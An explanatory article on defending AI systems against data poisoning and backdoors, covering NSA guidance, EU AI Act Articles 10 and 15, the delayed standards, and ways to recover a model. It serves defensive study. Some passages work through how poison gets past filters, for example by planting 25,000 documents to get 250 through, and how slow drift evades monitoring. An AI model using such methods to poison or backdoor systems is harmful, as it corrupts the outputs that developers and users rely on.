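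A valid signature doesn't prove that the contents are true. A clerk who records a defaulted loan as "repaid" can still give the entry a valid signature, and so can a thief with a stolen key. The signature is more useful afterwards, when investigators can see whose key signed the entry. The guidance gives a similar warning about content credentials, which are signed records of how someone made and edited a photograph or video.

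NSA also suggests that buyers ask for a formal certificate that a dataset or ready-made model is free of known compromised data, but a supplier could honestly certify a model with an undiscovered backdoor.

Access control limits who can read or change the data, but it can't stop a clerk whose job is to record loan outcomes from entering false ones. A bank could require a second person to approve each change, so a dishonest clerk would need an accomplice, but this would also slow down honest work.

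These measures do little to protect data from the open web, where strangers control the source. The NSA advises organisations that can't properly check web-crawled datasets to avoid them until there are better ways to establish trust. Developers of large language models could hardly follow this advice, because they depend on web text. The guidance also calls filtering training data a "best-effort endeavor" and says prescribing exact methods is impractical.

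### Filtering 100 million documents

One recommended check is to search new data for anomalies and remove suspicious items before every round of training. Suppose a developer collects 100 million documents, 250 of which are poisoned, and uses a filter that catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones.

| | Poisoned documents | Good documents |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 250 | 99,999,750 |
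| Removed | 247 or 248 | about 100,000 |
| Kept | 2 or 3 | about 99.9 million |

A developer with a filter this good could delete everything it flagged. Losing 0.1% of the good text would matter little to most developers, and the two or three remaining poisoned documents are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues.

Having people review all the flagged documents is harder to justify, because so few of them are poisoned:

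poisoned share of flagged documents = 247.5 / (247.5 + 100,000) = 0.25%, or about 1 in 400

At one minute per document, a person working 40 hours a week would need about 42 weeks to read them all. Reviewers also make mistakes, especially when almost everything they read is harmless. If they wrongly cleared 5% of the poisoned documents, about 12 would return to the training data, five times as many as the filter had missed.

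The number of false alarms grows with the size of the collection. If a billion documents included the same 250 poisoned ones, the filter would flag a million good documents and catch no more poisoned ones than before. Checking medical answers against a knowledge graph has the same problem when harmful answers are rare.

Reviewers can do more by reading a sample of the flagged documents. If most of the false alarms concern one small language or one rare illness, the filter may be deleting much of the honest text in that language or about that illness, even though the overall loss is only 0.1%. A few hundred documents would probably reveal such a pattern. Software can also group flagged documents that share an unusual phrase, such as a backdoor's trigger, so a reviewer can judge each group as a whole.

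The 99% in this example is optimistic, because a developer can measure a filter's success only on known poison. If the filter missed half the documents in a new kind of attack, 125 would remain, which might be enough for a backdoor. Even at the 99% rate, an attacker could get 250 documents past the filter by planting 25,000, which is only 0.025% of the collection. Some poison doesn't look anomalous, which is why TRIM missed false records hidden in the normal scatter of the data. If a chatbot also retrieves pages from the collection, two or three surviving poisoned pages could be the only ones on an obscure topic.

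### Monitoring for drift

Once a system is in use, NSA recommends monitoring its inputs and outputs and comparing new data with the training data. For example, suppose the applicants in a bank's training data had a mean income of $50,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000, and the bank receives 400 applications a week. The standard error of the weekly mean is

20,000 / √400 = $1,000

A weekly mean below $47,000 or above $53,000 would be more than three standard errors from $50,000, which is very unusual and should raise an alarm. If the data feed switched from yearly to monthly incomes, the mean would fall to about $4,200, and the bank would know within a week, without having to wait for loans to fail.

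This kind of monitoring doesn't detect a few false records, because one applicant who overstates their income by $100,000 raises the weekly mean by only $250. It can also miss a slow attack if the bank compares each week only with the week before. Someone who controlled the data feed could raise the mean by $500 a week, too little to notice, and the mean would be $13,000 too high after half a year. If the bank instead compared each week with the original training data, the alarm would probably sound within about six weeks.

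A real rise in incomes would set off the same alarm. NSA recommends regularly retraining the model on recent data to correct drift, but this is the wrong response to poisoning because the bank would be training its model on the false incomes and making them the new baseline. The bank should therefore find out why the data has changed before it retrains, for instance by checking a sample of incomes against tax records.

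### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. AI in some products already covered by EU safety law is also high-risk. A model that decides on personal loans would probably count as high-risk, while a chatbot for general questions normally would not.

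The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text of the rules on data governance. Developers of high-risk systems must have suitable procedures for the data they use to train and test a model, including its origin, labelling and cleaning, and must check for gaps and harmful biases. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for its purpose. The Commission's summary on the same page shortens this to "free of errors", which hardly any large dataset could be.

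Article 10 doesn't mention poisoning, but a developer who knows where the data came from and has checked it for errors is better prepared for an attack. The European Commission's *Article 15* does mention it, and its fifth paragraph requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs or performance. Developers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data, ready-made components and the inputs to a finished model. The fourth paragraph covers accidental faults and requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs are fed back in as input.

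The EU AI Act does not clearly cover some weak points in real systems. A dishonest clerk works for the bank and has authorised access, so the clerk may not count as an unauthorised third party. The Act also defines training data as data used to fit a system's parameters, but a tabular foundation model reads past loans at the moment of prediction without changing its parameters. Those loans therefore seem to be input data, and Article 10's rules on training data may not apply to them. Article 15 would still cover a false row that an outsider planted to cause a mistake.

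### New dates and exemptions

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so companies would have faced much higher costs. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the change as a general pause in AI regulation.

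If a high-risk system is on the market before the new date, the requirements apply only once its design changes significantly. A seller that has sold one unit by then can keep supplying the same model. A lender could therefore buy a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without the supplier having to meet Article 10 or 15. The explanatory part of the European Union's regulation doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as a design change, so the position of systems that retrain every month is unclear. Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

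The 2026 amendment moved machinery into a group of products to which only a few of the AI Act's articles apply. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission can also limit the Act's requirements for other products if existing safety law protects people at least as well. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows that research and testing before a system goes on the market are exempt, as are systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

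A separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Developers have to document these models and publish a summary of the training content. For the most powerful models, they must also assess serious risks and provide adequate cybersecurity. Articles 10 and 15 don't apply to a general-purpose model on its own. But if a company builds a high-risk system from one, the system has to meet Article 15, which mentions poisoned ready-made components. The company usually can't inspect the text the model learned from, so it has to rely on its own tests and the developer's assurances.

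### Unfinished technical standards

The Act sets goals and leaves most of the methods to technical standards written by two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the law. If it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

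Work on the standards is well behind schedule. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows the deadline moving from April 2025 to August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, to save time, a draft could skip the final formal vote if its public consultation was positive. Comments would then wait for the next version.

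The law firm CMS reports that supporters say this balances urgency and openness, while several members of the technical committee warned that it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The critics have a good point about poisoning, because an expert might spot a way around a recommended defence during the consultation and the standard could still be published with that flaw. But without a standard, each company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" protection means.

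Of the standards being developed for the EU AI Act, the one on quality management is the furthest along. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as applicable from 14 October 2026. The two standards most relevant to poisoning, on cybersecurity and on datasets, were still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the German consultation on the cybersecurity draft.

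That draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has separate requirements for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, and for testing a system's resistance to it. Its definition of poisoning is broader than the one in Article 15 because it includes false data that a system retrieves or reads while in use. A developer who can't reasonably use a recommended technique may choose another and justify the choice in writing. The draft states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, so a company could follow the final standard and still have a poisoned system.

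The dataset standard depends partly on the cybersecurity one. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* outlines a June 2025 version whose sections on poisoned data and poisoned labels both referred to the cybersecurity standard.

Companies can already use ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), a European standard that sets basic security requirements for AI. According to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, the standard treats data poisoning as a threat that needs its own defences.

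### Dated copies and the search for the cause

Article 15 requires developers to be able to resolve an attack but doesn't say how. The simplest preparation is to keep dated copies of the data and of each model, with a record of which data trained which model. Suppose a bank retrains its loan model every month and discovers in September that an intruder had been altering records since 10 May. It can return to its April model while it repairs the data. That model will be somewhat out of date, but it was trained before the intruder's changes began.

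Backup copies have to go back to before the poisoning began. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a hospital would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice poisoning, so a hospital that keeps copies for only three months might find that all of them are poisoned. Anyone who can alter the live data should not have access to the copies. A hospital may not be able to keep every copy forever, because old records take up space and privacy law may require it to delete some of them.

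If nobody knows when the poisoning began, investigators have to work back from a wrong answer. This is fairly easy if the system read the false data when it answered and the operator saved the passages or table rows it used. It is harder if the false data was used in training, because every training record affected the same parameters. The direct test is to remove one record, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. A computer can do this for every record in seconds if the model is a dosing equation fitted to a few hundred patients. This is not feasible for a language model trained on billions of documents, so researchers have to estimate each document's influence.

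Testing one record at a time can also understate the damage when several false records support each other. In the six-record dosing example, a second copy of the false record (5,0) would lower the prediction at 5 further, to 4.55. The effects of removing the copies are:

| Removed | Prediction at 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither copy | 4.55 | – |
| One copy | 6.25 | +1.70 |
| Both copies | 10.00 | +5.45 |

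Each copy alone seems to account for an error of 1.70, but together the copies cause an error of 5.45. With 250 poisoned documents, removing any one would probably make no visible difference. Records of where each document came from help because investigators who confirm that one document is false can then find everything else from the same source.

Matching text is another clue, although it may not identify the source. The RT article that Llama 3.1 reproduced could have come from a reprint, so blocking RT's own site might not have kept it out of the training data.

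### Retraining or repairing a model

Developers can reliably eliminate the influence of false data by removing it and training a new model from scratch, as long as they have found all of it. Retraining may take minutes for a loan model, but for a large language model it can mean repeating most of the original expense. Going back to an earlier copy of the model saves work only if the false data was introduced late in training. Developers usually mix web text in random order, so a copy from halfway through training has already learned from about half of the poisoned documents.

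A developer can limit retraining by dividing the data into, say, ten parts and training a separate model on each. One false record then affects only one model, and only that model needs retraining. NSA recommends combining several models for a related reason: a majority vote can override the few that poison affects. But each model learns from less data and may be less accurate. The method also fails when the poison is widely spread. If 250 poisoned documents are distributed at random among ten parts, every part will almost certainly contain some.

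Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen records without full retraining, but it requires a list of those records, which a developer may not have. NSA also suggests adding good data to outnumber the bad, but according to its guidance this works only during training, so it is no substitute for unlearning in a finished model.

Developers can still train a poisoned model further, and results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this works best when they know what to correct. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated a backdoor by training the model on examples that directly contradicted the planted behaviour. More general training had little effect in studies by Alber and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, and only a partial effect in one by Graf and colleagues.

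Confirming that a repair has worked is also difficult. If a repaired model gives no false answers in 1,000 separate tests of a known falsehood, the developer can be about 95% confident that it answers fewer than 0.3% of such questions falsely, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. The same tests can't detect a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't rule out that the backdoor remains, so it is safer to retrain the model on data that predates the attack.
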